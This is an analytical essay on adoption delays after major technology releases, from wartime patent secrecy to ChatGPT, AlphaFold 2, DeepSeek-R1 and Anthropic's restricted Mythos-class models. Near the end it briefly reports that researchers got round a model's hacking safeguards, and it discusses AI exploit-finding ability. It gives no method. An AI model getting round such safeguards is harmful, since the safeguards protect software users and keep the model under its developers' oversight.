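Patent records avoid some of the bias towards memorable successes because they also include thousands of forgotten inventions. In July 1940, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors who disobeyed could lose their patent rights and, from 1941, also face fines and prison. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, for roughly one application in 25. The orders covered radar and cryptography, but also synthetic rubber and new ways to make fuel. On 30 November 1945, the office cancelled nearly all of the remaining orders, which was something like releasing thousands of inventions at once.

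In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used archives to identify 8,475 of the secret applications, excluding those from the atomic bomb project. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. To check whether secrecy had worked, Gross traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than words from non-secret ones. Their use jumped in 1945, almost as soon as the law allowed the inventions to be disclosed, and stayed higher for at least a decade. This is evidence that the vocabulary of the inventions spread quickly, but not necessarily the inventions themselves.

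Products took longer to appear. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 word stems that named new chemicals or processes. About 10% of the stems from ordinary patents appeared in a given catalogue. Almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 edition, when the secrecy orders were still in force, or in the 1946 edition, after they had ended. By the 1949 edition, the two groups no longer differed significantly. This suggests a product delay of between a few months and four years. However, the data cover only one company, and a chemical manufacturer with existing factories and customers should have been quicker than most.

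Gross mainly examined whether secrecy had held back follow-on inventions, which build on earlier ones. Simply comparing secret patents with non-secret ones would be misleading, because officials chose to hide the more important inventions. Secret patents later received over one and a half times as many citations from other patents as typical patents of the same kind and year. But most of the secrecy orders ended together, so an application from 1940 could spend five years in secrecy and one from 1945 only a few months. Gross therefore compared secret and non-secret patents in the same technical class for each filing year, and looked at how the difference changed from 1940 to 1945.

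Across all inventors, he found no significant effect on whether a patent was ever cited. Among inventors without a contract from the wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than secret patents from 1940. Another 13,131 patents that officials considered for secrecy but did not make secret showed no such pattern, so selection for review alone does not explain the result.

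Secrecy did the most harm to modest inventions. It affected whether a patent received one or two citations, but Gross could not detect an effect on whether it received many. The effect was also temporary. Patents that had spent less time in secrecy attracted more citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but not from much later ones. This fits the idea that the economy lost one generation of follow-on work to secrecy, and that inventors eventually resumed building on the once-secret inventions.

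The research office's contractors showed no detectable harm from secrecy. They could ask permission to share their secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so some of the people best placed to build on the work could see it. An AI company might get a similar benefit by giving selected organisations early access to a model it withheld for security reasons, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

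*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studied more recent secrecy orders and found a larger effect. It identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had spent time under an order. Since nobody can cite a secret patent, the study examined citations to the older patents on which the secret ones had built. If a new type of antenna is secret, engineers are less likely to develop that line of antennas further, so its published predecessors should also attract fewer citations.

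The study matched these predecessors with similar patents whose successors had been published normally. The controls came from the same class and year and had received the same number of citations until the secrecy order began. The main comparison, limited to orders of more than three years, covered 505 predecessors of secret patents and 1,244 controls. During the secret period, the predecessors received 1.35 fewer citations than the controls, a reduction of about 41% relative to the average. A statistical method better suited to counts gave a reduction of 29%. Orders shorter than a year had no detectable effect, as expected, because the patent office published ordinary applications only when it granted them, typically after about two years.

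Citations did not catch up after release. In the five years after publication, the predecessors of secret patents gained about 1.3 citations each, compared with 2.5 for the controls. Inventors may have moved on to other problems. They may also have kept later work in the same field out of the patent system, which would make the loss of invention look larger than it was. de Rassenfosse and colleagues tested the second explanation by separating companies that did military research from the rest, since they would know most about secrecy orders. Citations from the other companies fell by an even larger proportion, which makes that explanation less likely.

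Both studies measure later patents, not how many people used an invention, so they bear mainly on the product delay. The inventions are also unusual because, as Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, the vast majority of secrecy orders fall on government inventors or people working under government contracts. Still, a one-step AI release would probably cause losses similar to those the studies found. While a model stays inside a laboratory, other companies cannot build connections to record-keeping systems, testing tools or specialised products around it, so most of that work has yet to begin on release day.

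## The GPT-3 interface for developers and ChatGPT

Between 2020 and 2022, thousands of developers could build on a powerful language model, whereas secrecy had kept other companies from building on wartime inventions. Yet most people had never used such a model until OpenAI released ChatGPT. The launch is close to a natural experiment because OpenAI built the new product on a model that was not much better than those it already sold, and tens of millions of people were using it within two months.

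### How long the product delay lasted

GPT-3 was a language model that continued whatever text a person gave it. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI began offering it through an application programming interface (API), which let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. Developers could "program" the model by showing it a few examples of what they wanted (OpenAI, 2020), but they first had to apply to join a private trial. In September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had received tens of thousands of applications and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

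The waiting list lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI let developers in supported countries sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021). By then the interface also offered models that were better at following plain instructions, and OpenAI released another, InstructGPT, in January 2022. A model in the next series, GPT-3.5, finished training early that year, according to OpenAI (2022). ChatGPT, a version of this model with further training on conversations, came out on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview".

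Product delay accounts for only part of the almost two and a half years that the whole sequence took. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that the company had discussed building a chatbot before it launched the interface, but did not think the model was good enough. If he is right, OpenAI spent roughly the first year and a half waiting for a better model, and the product delay lasted only about ten months, from early 2022 to November.

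Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, gave a similar figure in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an MIT Technology Review interview with four people who built it. He said that the same basic models had been on the interface for almost a year, and he did not consider ChatGPT fundamentally more capable than what came before. In the same interview, John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, said that the models hardly differed on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and easier to use.

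Equal benchmark scores don't mean the models were equally good to talk to. Schulman also said ChatGPT was better at working out what a user wanted, and his colleague Liam Fedus said the added conversational data had made a big difference. In an example from OpenAI's launch post, InstructGPT was told that Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015 and wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. OpenAI picked the example, but it shows a kind of improvement that matters a lot in conversation and that a test of factual knowledge could miss.

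Outside developers also had very little time with a model trained the way ChatGPT was. VentureBeat (2022) reported that OpenAI added a new GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, to the interface only two days before ChatGPT came out. Its predecessor had learned by imitating good answers. The new model, like ChatGPT, was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The figure of "almost a year" is therefore right for the underlying model but too long for the version that people liked.

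### How many people used it

Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to succeed. The programmer Willison (2023) quotes an account of the launch in which employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Its project manager, Nick Turley, told Witt for a New York Times article that the plan had been to wind the demo down and use its lessons to build the real product.

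The best-known figure is 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported this for Reuters as an estimate by the bank UBS, based on data from the web analytics firm Similarweb. UBS also estimated that ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day. But at about the same time, two people with knowledge of the figures told The New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day.

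Willison considers the lower figure much more reliable because Similarweb estimates traffic using data from some people's browser extensions. Any difference in how the two sources defined a "user" can't explain the gap between their daily figures. One visitor can make several visits, so there should be more visits than visitors, but the reported number of visits is less than half the reported number of visitors. At least one source was therefore badly wrong, and the one that drew on inside knowledge is safer to use.

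Even 30 million ChatGPT users in two months was unusually fast growth. Picciano notes in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* that Instagram took nearly a year to reach its first 10 million. Both figures measure only early uptake, though, and include people who tried the product once and never returned.

### What changed at the same time

A clean experiment would have changed only the interface. OpenAI changed at least six things.

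| | Developer interface, 2020–22 | ChatGPT at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Text for the model to complete | A conversation with follow-up questions |
| Training | Continuing text, later following instructions | Following instructions in conversation |
| Price | Paid, after a free trial | Free |
| Skill needed | Usually some programming | Typing |
| Permission | Waiting list until November 2021, and OpenAI's approval for most apps until October 2022 | An account |
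| Publicity | Mostly among developers | Screenshots all over Twitter |

Being able to use ChatGPT without writing code probably mattered less than it seems, because the GPT-3 interface already came with the Playground, a web page where anyone with an account could type text and see the model's reply. From November 2021, a determined person could have held a rough conversation there. Altman recalls that developers did this for fun, and that this encouraged OpenAI to build a proper chatbot.

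Price probably mattered more. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the interface would be free only for a two-month trial. After that, a start-up that built a chatbot on it would have had to pay OpenAI for every conversation, so it could hardly have given the service away to millions of people. OpenAI could bear the cost while it looked for savings. When it offered ChatGPT's model to developers, it had cut the cost by 90% since December, according to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*.

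ChatGPT's pre-release testers offer a hint about the effect of publicity, because they had the chat format and the new training but no crowd of other users sharing their best conversations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use ChatGPT. Fedus remembers the private trial more fondly and says it gave the team confidence that people might enjoy the product. Two hundred testers are too few to settle the question, but the chat format did not make demand obvious by itself.

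OpenAI had discouraged other companies from building a general chatbot, which is the biggest problem with crediting the chat format. According to *Going live*, a chapter in a Packt guide for developers, any app with more than five users counted as live and needed OpenAI's approval. In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asked about open-ended conversational AI and was told it wasn't allowed, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or ask it for medical or legal advice. A developer in another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, complained that a rule change had made an app unacceptable halfway through its development.

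One such chatbot, Jason Rohrer's Project December, let people create their own characters with GPT-3, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. Futurism reports that OpenAI told Rohrer in September 2021 to restrict the project or shut it down.

OpenAI dropped its approval requirement for developers' apps on 25 October 2022 and its registration requirement on 9 November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson later told TechCrunch that the overwhelming majority of apps had passed the review, but that excludes apps that developers never proposed because they had read the rules. Part of the ten-month delay therefore came from OpenAI's policy and is weak evidence of how long it takes to think of a product or build one.

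### Products that already had users

GPT-3 was already in use before ChatGPT. In March 2021, OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 apps were built on the model and together produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day. By the autumn of 2022, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and Jasper, which drafts marketing copy, both ran on OpenAI's models and had paying customers.

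If ChatGPT had five million visits a day in early 2023, it would have needed to write 900 words per visit to match GPT-3's daily output in 2021. Measured by output, GPT-3 may have been used as much in 2021 as ChatGPT was soon after its launch. The comparison is rough, because software can generate thousands of product descriptions that hardly anybody reads. Still, GPT-3 was in use before there was a chat window, and many people had probably read its writing without knowing it.

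GPT-3 lacked a wide range of uses. Altman says that copywriting was the only category in which companies built a real business on it. Copywriting suited a fluent but unreliable model, since a marketing writer can throw away nine bad slogans and keep the tenth. Similarly, a programmer using Copilot can ignore a bad suggestion and keep typing. Copywriting apps and Copilot both spared users from working out how to phrase a request, but each did so for only one kind of work. ChatGPT let people try the model on whatever they were doing, and they found uses that no company had thought worth building an app for.

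### What this implies for a one-step release

A capability jump need not spread on its own, even if the developer sells access to it. Once a good enough model existed, the engineering was fairly quick. Schulman says that testers had been using earlier versions of ChatGPT for a few months before the launch. The harder part was realising that the public would want it. Altman recalls that most people at OpenAI did not want to release a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, because they didn't expect anyone to be impressed. Staff had been using GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, and Brockman says that they could see only the older model's flaws.

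Using a model internally may not fully prepare a developer for its release. A developer that had used a secret model for two years would know a lot about what it could do, but might misjudge what outsiders would do with it. The people chatting in the Playground gave OpenAI a clue that it would not have had if it had kept GPT-3 to itself.

OpenAI also came close to releasing a larger jump in one step. It originally planned to launch the chatbot with GPT-4, which would have given the public a new interface and a much better model on the same day. Altman preferred to release them separately, partly because together they would have felt to many people like a machine passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Brockman saw launching ChatGPT as a chance to test the company's infrastructure before GPT-4 arrived.

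Releasing a weaker model first gave OpenAI a needed test of its infrastructure. Each day's surge of users broke the servers, and for a while the login system was also a bottleneck. Altman thinks that GPT-4 would have drawn even more people, and that the lower demand for a worse model was important in getting the company through the first months. So a one-step release would probably have increased demand for the chatbot without letting many more people use it, much as limited supply slowed the spread of penicillin in 1944. That limit would have lasted only until OpenAI added computers and made the model cheaper to run.

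When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, subscribers could select it in the chat window they already used, without finding a new product or learning a new way of working. ChatGPT has since grown to about a billion users, according to Brockman. OpenAI can offer them a better model in a day, although default settings affect how many use it. The ten-month delay of 2022 should not recur for improvements that people can benefit from by typing the same sort of question as before.

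A different kind of system might again be held back by the lack of a suitable interface. A new model that gave much better answers to questions about symptoms would need only a chat window. If the model could instead run a clinic's billing for a month without help, the clinic would need a way to give it access to the accounts, limit what it could spend and see what it had done, which a chat window can't easily provide.

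Brockman sees the same problem in ChatGPT. He says chat is not necessarily a good match for more intelligent models, because someone who uses ChatGPT in place of a search engine may not notice that the model has improved. He also grants some truth in the charge that OpenAI was late to agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. OpenAI has since built a new version of ChatGPT on Codex, its programming agent. Brockman calls bringing a billion people along to new uses a problem of "change management".

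The next such delay could be shorter. For about two years, developers had to write a separate connector for each program an agent used, and many programs offered no way to connect. Brockman says that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, can operate ordinary software through the screen as a person does, which would make much of that work unnecessary. A model can now also suggest uses that its owner has not thought of, which GPT-3 could not do reliably. Some start-ups build products before the models are good enough to run them. But Brockman also says that OpenAI is still working on the controls companies need to supervise such a system, so even OpenAI, with a billion users, had not finished the product when the model was ready.

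## Large improvements released through channels already in use

Like GPT-4, other improvements have reached people through software or institutions already in place. Researchers have studied three in some detail: eBay's translation software in 2014, the protein-prediction system AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. These cases indicate roughly how much delay remains when people can get a new capability through channels they already use.

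### eBay's translation software

In early 2014, eBay used Microsoft's Bing Translator to match searches by shoppers in Mexico with American sellers' English listings. Bing translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female". That May, eBay switched to its own system for Latin America, which translated the phrase as "women's clothing". In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) used the switch to measure how better translation affected trade.

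eBay had tested both systems on its 500 most common queries, with three language experts voting on each translation. The experts accepted 84.4% of Bing's translations and 91.4% of the new system's. The researchers call this a moderate improvement, though it cut the share of bad translations by nearly half, from 15.6% to 8.6%. In July 2014, eBay began using the new system for the titles of items as well.

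Exports might have grown in 2014 anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough. The researchers compared the change in American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with the change in their exports to countries where eBay had not introduced the system. In symbols, they estimated

log Y = β(T × Post) + γR + η + ξ + ε

where Y is exports to a given country in a given month. T is 1 for the Spanish-speaking countries and 0 for the others, and Post is 1 after the switch and 0 before it. R is the exchange rate, η allows for lasting differences between countries, ξ allows for things that affect every country in the same month, such as Christmas, and ε is whatever remains. The coefficient β is therefore the extra growth in the countries that got the new system. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown alike, and their exports had moved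 together during the year before the switch.

The number of items exported rose by 17.5% when the researchers compared the six months before and after the switch, and by 20.9% when they compared the twelve months before and after. The longer period may give a higher figure partly because eBay translated only queries in the first two months. The dollar value of exports rose less, by 13.1% to 17.0%, because average prices fell slightly. As a check, the researchers compared eBay's exports with all American exports to the same Latin American countries and estimated an increase of 11.8% to 13.3%. The version later published in a journal has a lower headline figure of 10.9%, according to Dizikes in *When machine learning packs an economic punch*.

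Other patterns in the data also suggest that translation was the cause. Exports grew most for items with long titles, for products such as antiques and clothes that are hard to identify from a product code, and among less experienced buyers. The number of newly registered buyers in Latin America did not grow unusually fast, so an advertising campaign is an unlikely explanation.

Neither buyers nor sellers had to decide to adopt eBay's new translator. Sellers kept writing their listings in English, and the software translated buyers' queries into English and listing titles into the buyers' language. Buyers typed into the same search box as before and may never have noticed the change. Payment and shipping already worked, so there was hardly anything to reorganise.

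Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose a digital platform partly for this reason. They wanted a setting where AI could have an economic effect without the slow business changes that usually have to come first, so their result is near the fast end of the range. Brynjolfsson told Dizikes that in many other cases the necessary changes are much more complicated and the benefits take longer. The study also stops after a year, too early to show whether American sellers began to stock goods for Latin American customers.

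### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, so researchers had long tried to predict the shape from that order alone.

Researchers who predict protein structures have tested their methods since 1994 in a contest held every two years. Contestants predict structures that other scientists have solved but not yet published, and the organisers score each prediction out of 100 by how many amino acids are close to the right place. The organisers had long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that the winners' average scores rarely passed 40 up to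 2016. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in November 2020, which shocked many people at the contest.

Structural biologists had to wait about eight months after AlphaFold 2's results were announced to use it. In July 2021, DeepMind released the code and put 365,000 predicted structures in a free database, including almost all human proteins. In July 2022, it expanded the database to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every known protein. Researchers had determined about 130,000 different structures by experiment in half a century.

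Among AI systems, this is one of the closest matches to a one-step release. The improvement was large and mostly unexpected, and the public never had a version that scored halfway between 60 and 90.

The predictions were easy to adopt because they fitted into a step that many structural biologists already performed. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from how the X-rays scatter. Starting from a similar structure as a guess, a technique called molecular replacement, makes this much easier. Before 2021, the guess nearly always came from the experimentally solved structure of a related protein, so the technique was hard to use on proteins unlike any already solved. Researchers could now use a predicted structure instead, in the same software.

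Hill and Stein traced the change in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. Before the release, researchers were about 40 percentage points less likely to use molecular replacement on proteins without a close solved relative than on other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points. By then, more than half of the researchers who used the technique on proteins without such a relative and reported their starting structure had started from an AlphaFold prediction. For proteins with a relative, the share was about 10%, because researchers already had an adequate starting guess. The archive probably makes uptake look slower than it was, since researchers typically deposit a structure 11 months after collecting the data.

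Structural biologists kept depositing new experimental structures at about the same rate as before AlphaFold 2's release, and most of the deposits near the end of the period came from data collected after it. One reason is that AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a researcher may want to know its shape when a drug is attached. Even in its very high-confidence predictions, about 10% of amino acids are in the wrong place. Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that experts keep doing the work they trained for even when it adds little.

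Effects on other research took longer. Only about 8% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's main sample had an experimental structure before July 2021, so AlphaFold 2 gave biologists much more new information about the other 92%. Hill and Stein compared the growth in papers about the two groups, excluding papers that only reported structures. Papers about proteins without an earlier experimental structure grew by 16% to 25% more than papers about proteins with one, and by 35% to 40% more in 2024 alone. The effect appeared first in studies of what proteins do, and from about 2023 in studies of their role in disease.

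A case from fertility research suggests why this took years. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure of another protein, Tmem81, helped the team guess that Bouncer recognises three sperm proteins joined together. The team then had to test this experimentally, and published the result in 2024.

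Hill and Stein found no effect on early drug development. They counted published tests of whether a chemical attaches to a given protein, which is one of the first steps towards a drug. The count did not grow faster for the newly predicted proteins in the three years after release. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. But a lack of effect is plausible, because before chemists look for a drug that acts on a protein, someone has to show through work on cells and animals that the protein matters in a disease.

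Even a promising compound usually needs many more years of testing. Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years, but the HIV drug saquinavir was approved in 1995, only about six years after the first structure of its target was published in 1989. Regulators had sped up their reviews because of the AIDS epidemic. The later steps can therefore become faster, but better protein structures alone would not have sped them up.

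In the newest study, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) measured how much of each of about 530,000 proteins AlphaFold 2 could predict with high confidence. They estimate that AlphaFold 2's release raised the rate of experimental structure deposits by 41% for proteins it could predict in full. Further structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and structures with new kinds of fold became less common.

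This can be consistent with the flat total that Hill and Stein report, since deposits can rise for well-predicted proteins relative to others while the total stays the same. The two studies' findings on unsolved proteins are also compatible if biologists were willing to write about these proteins using predictions while experimenters saw less reason to solve them. But Hill and Stein cite a conflicting result from Qian, who found that experimenters moved away from well-predicted proteins.

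Google DeepMind (2025) is more positive, reporting that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known ones. The figure comes from a study by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that acknowledges DeepMind's support for the analysis. Differences between users and other researchers may also reflect talent rather than the tool, and Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. The Innovation Growth Lab describes the effect on patents and clinical research as moderate and mixed, and calls integration with existing methods the bottleneck.

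### DeepSeek-R1 in China

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that R1 put Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier", which apparently surprised China's leaders. They responded by encouraging local governments to adopt AI faster.

It is harder to say how large the improvement was for a Chinese hospital, because R1 was also cheap and free to modify. A hospital could run it on its own computers and keep patients' data in the building. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists cost, infrastructure and licensing restrictions among the reasons hospitals had made little use of language models before 2025. Some of the rapid adoption that followed was therefore a response to the price and the licence, and would not have happened with an equally capable model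 available only through an expensive foreign service.

Jiang and colleagues searched the websites and social media accounts of China's top 100 hospitals for DeepSeek installations. The first they found dates from 10 February 2025, less than four weeks after the release. Buying hospital software usually takes far longer. A month after that first installation there were 37, in 33 hospitals, and by the end of June there were 58, in 48 hospitals. Half were meant to help with medical records and 60% with diagnosis. Beyond the top 100, at least 300 Chinese hospitals had adopted DeepSeek by early March, according to Shen's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'*.

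Local governments moved just as quickly. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. Beijing's city government offered businesses an "AI civil servant" to answer questions about registration and forms. Companies adopted DeepSeek too. The port of Ningbo-Zhoushan announced within three weeks that it was using DeepSeek to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals, although other software must have done the recognising because R1 could read only text.

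Nearly all of these counts are based on announcements. Jiang and colleagues used the date of a hospital's first official notice as the installation date. Only 21 of the 58 notices mentioned any testing beforehand. Thirteen gave results, but none described how the hospital had obtained them.

*Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarises a Chinese report on "all-in-one machines", servers sold with DeepSeek already installed. Many state-owned companies and local governments had bought them. Sellers often announced that a product was ready before adapting it to the customer. Hospital managers asked no questions at demonstrations. Large hospitals found that a machine could not serve enough staff at once, while small ones had record systems too old to connect. From April, enquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten.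 The reporter found only one leading vendor with repeat sales, of two machines to a research institute.

Salespeople's complaints are weak evidence about use, and customers could have moved to cloud services instead of buying a second machine. A survey of hospital staff measures use more directly. In *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions. Of the respondents, 43.3% said their institution had installed DeepSeek, but 80.4% of the whole sample had never used it to write clinical records.

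Some of those people worked at institutions that had not installed DeepSeek. Even if all 112 who had used it for records worked at institutions that had, they would make up only about 45% of the surveyed staff there. The researchers submitted the paper in May 2026, so the answers date from at most 16 months after R1's release. They recruited people online through professional networks, which may have attracted staff interested in AI and made use look more common than it was. But this question covered only records, so a doctor who used DeepSeek only to help with a diagnosis would not count.

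In its *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (October 2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China told government departments to avoid "forced or ineffective usage" and redundant systems. It said counties should generally share the models of higher-level governments instead of building their own.

There are signs of deeper use a year later. Xinhua's *AI drives digital transformation in China's primary care* (2026) reports that some community health centres have moved from AI programs that doctors had to open separately to prompts inside the record systems they already use. Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in reporting good news, and it does not say how many centres have made the change or whether they use DeepSeek. Still, the first installations often lacked this sort of engineering.

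### Where the delays remained

| | eBay translation | AlphaFold 2 | DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Acceptable query translations up from 84.4% to 91.4% | Contest score up from nearly 60 to nearly 90 | No single measure |
| Channel | eBay's own search box | Free database and existing laboratory software | Hospitals' own computers |
| Who had to decide to use it | Nobody outside eBay | Each research team | Managers, then each doctor |
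| First use | Immediately | Soon after the July 2021 release | First announced installation within four weeks |
| Later effects | Exports up by 11% to 21% within a year | More basic research within three years, but no detected rise in early drug testing | Most surveyed staff had never used it for records |

The number of separate decisions needed to adopt a tool explains much of the difference in uptake. eBay could switch every shopper in a country to the new translator at once. A structural biologist had to choose to use AlphaFold 2, but could decide alone and test it on data they already had. In a Chinese hospital, the manager's decision to install DeepSeek only gave doctors the option of using it, so for most of the staff the uptake delay began at installation.

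Larger improvements did not reliably bring faster results. eBay's translator was only moderately better than Bing, but it raised exports within months because some buyers had needed only a clearer item title to make a purchase. AlphaFold 2 was a far larger advance, but a company developing a drug still had to establish what the protein did and test compounds in animals and people. Greater accuracy would have done little to speed up those steps. The three cases come from such different fields, though, that we cannot isolate the effect of an improvement's size by comparing them.

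They also don't show whether a staged release would have spread more slowly. DeepMind never offered crystallographers a version of AlphaFold that scored 75, so nobody can tell whether practice with it would have helped or discouraged them.

All three improvements also fitted tasks that people already performed. Shoppers already searched, crystallographers needed a starting structure, and doctors wrote records. The 2014 export figures don't show how long an eBay seller would take to let a more capable system run the whole business.

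## The restricted and then general release of Claude Mythos-class models

Anyone could use AlphaFold 2 and DeepSeek-R1 once they were released. But in April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model from the public because it was skilled at hacking, and let about 50 organisations use it to look for security flaws in software. Two months later, Anthropic released a version for general use with the hacking ability blocked. Public records make it possible to follow what the early users did with the model and how long attackers had to wait for a similar one.

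### From restricted to general release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a model that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public, and wanted better safeguards before releasing other models as capable. Anthropic gave access to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, along with up to $100 million of free use.

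Many of these partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Amazon's cloud service offered it to approved customers on the day of the announcement, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). The product delay and the uptake delay were close to zero for this group. But Anthropic had picked organisations with security teams, an urgent reason to use the model and little or nothing to pay, so their speed is poor evidence of how quickly an average firm would have started. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic was adding more partners by early June.

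On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is for approved defenders and has fewer safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Requests were passed on in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient.

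The release lasted three days. On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that kept foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it shut both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates their return to 1 July, with a new classifier that also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

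In this case, greater capability made the delay longer. A weaker model would probably not have needed nine weeks of work on safeguards or provoked an export order. Even after July, the public could use the model's programming and research abilities but not the ability that had led Anthropic to withhold it. Security professionals still have to apply to use that ability, and since October they have had three levels of access to choose from.

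### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses public evidence to estimate the size of the jump. It combines scores from about 15 tests, most of which measure whether a model can turn a flaw into an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

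The trend may have been getting steeper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Both new models then beat the faster estimate. If progress had already sped up, a straight line through older models would make Mythos Preview look more exceptional than it was. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

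Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. They were also spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The browser maker Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, but that comparison does not control for effort either. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI tools on their code before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

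Epoch AI thinks the practical gain lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. Later data cast doubt on the improvement in judgment. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

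### From a flaw to an installed fix

Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone confirms it and reports it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers write a fix, and users install it. Anthropic used Claude to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard gives the number of flaws at each stage on 2 November. A mailing-list post hosted by the security project Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's figures for 22 May.

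| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
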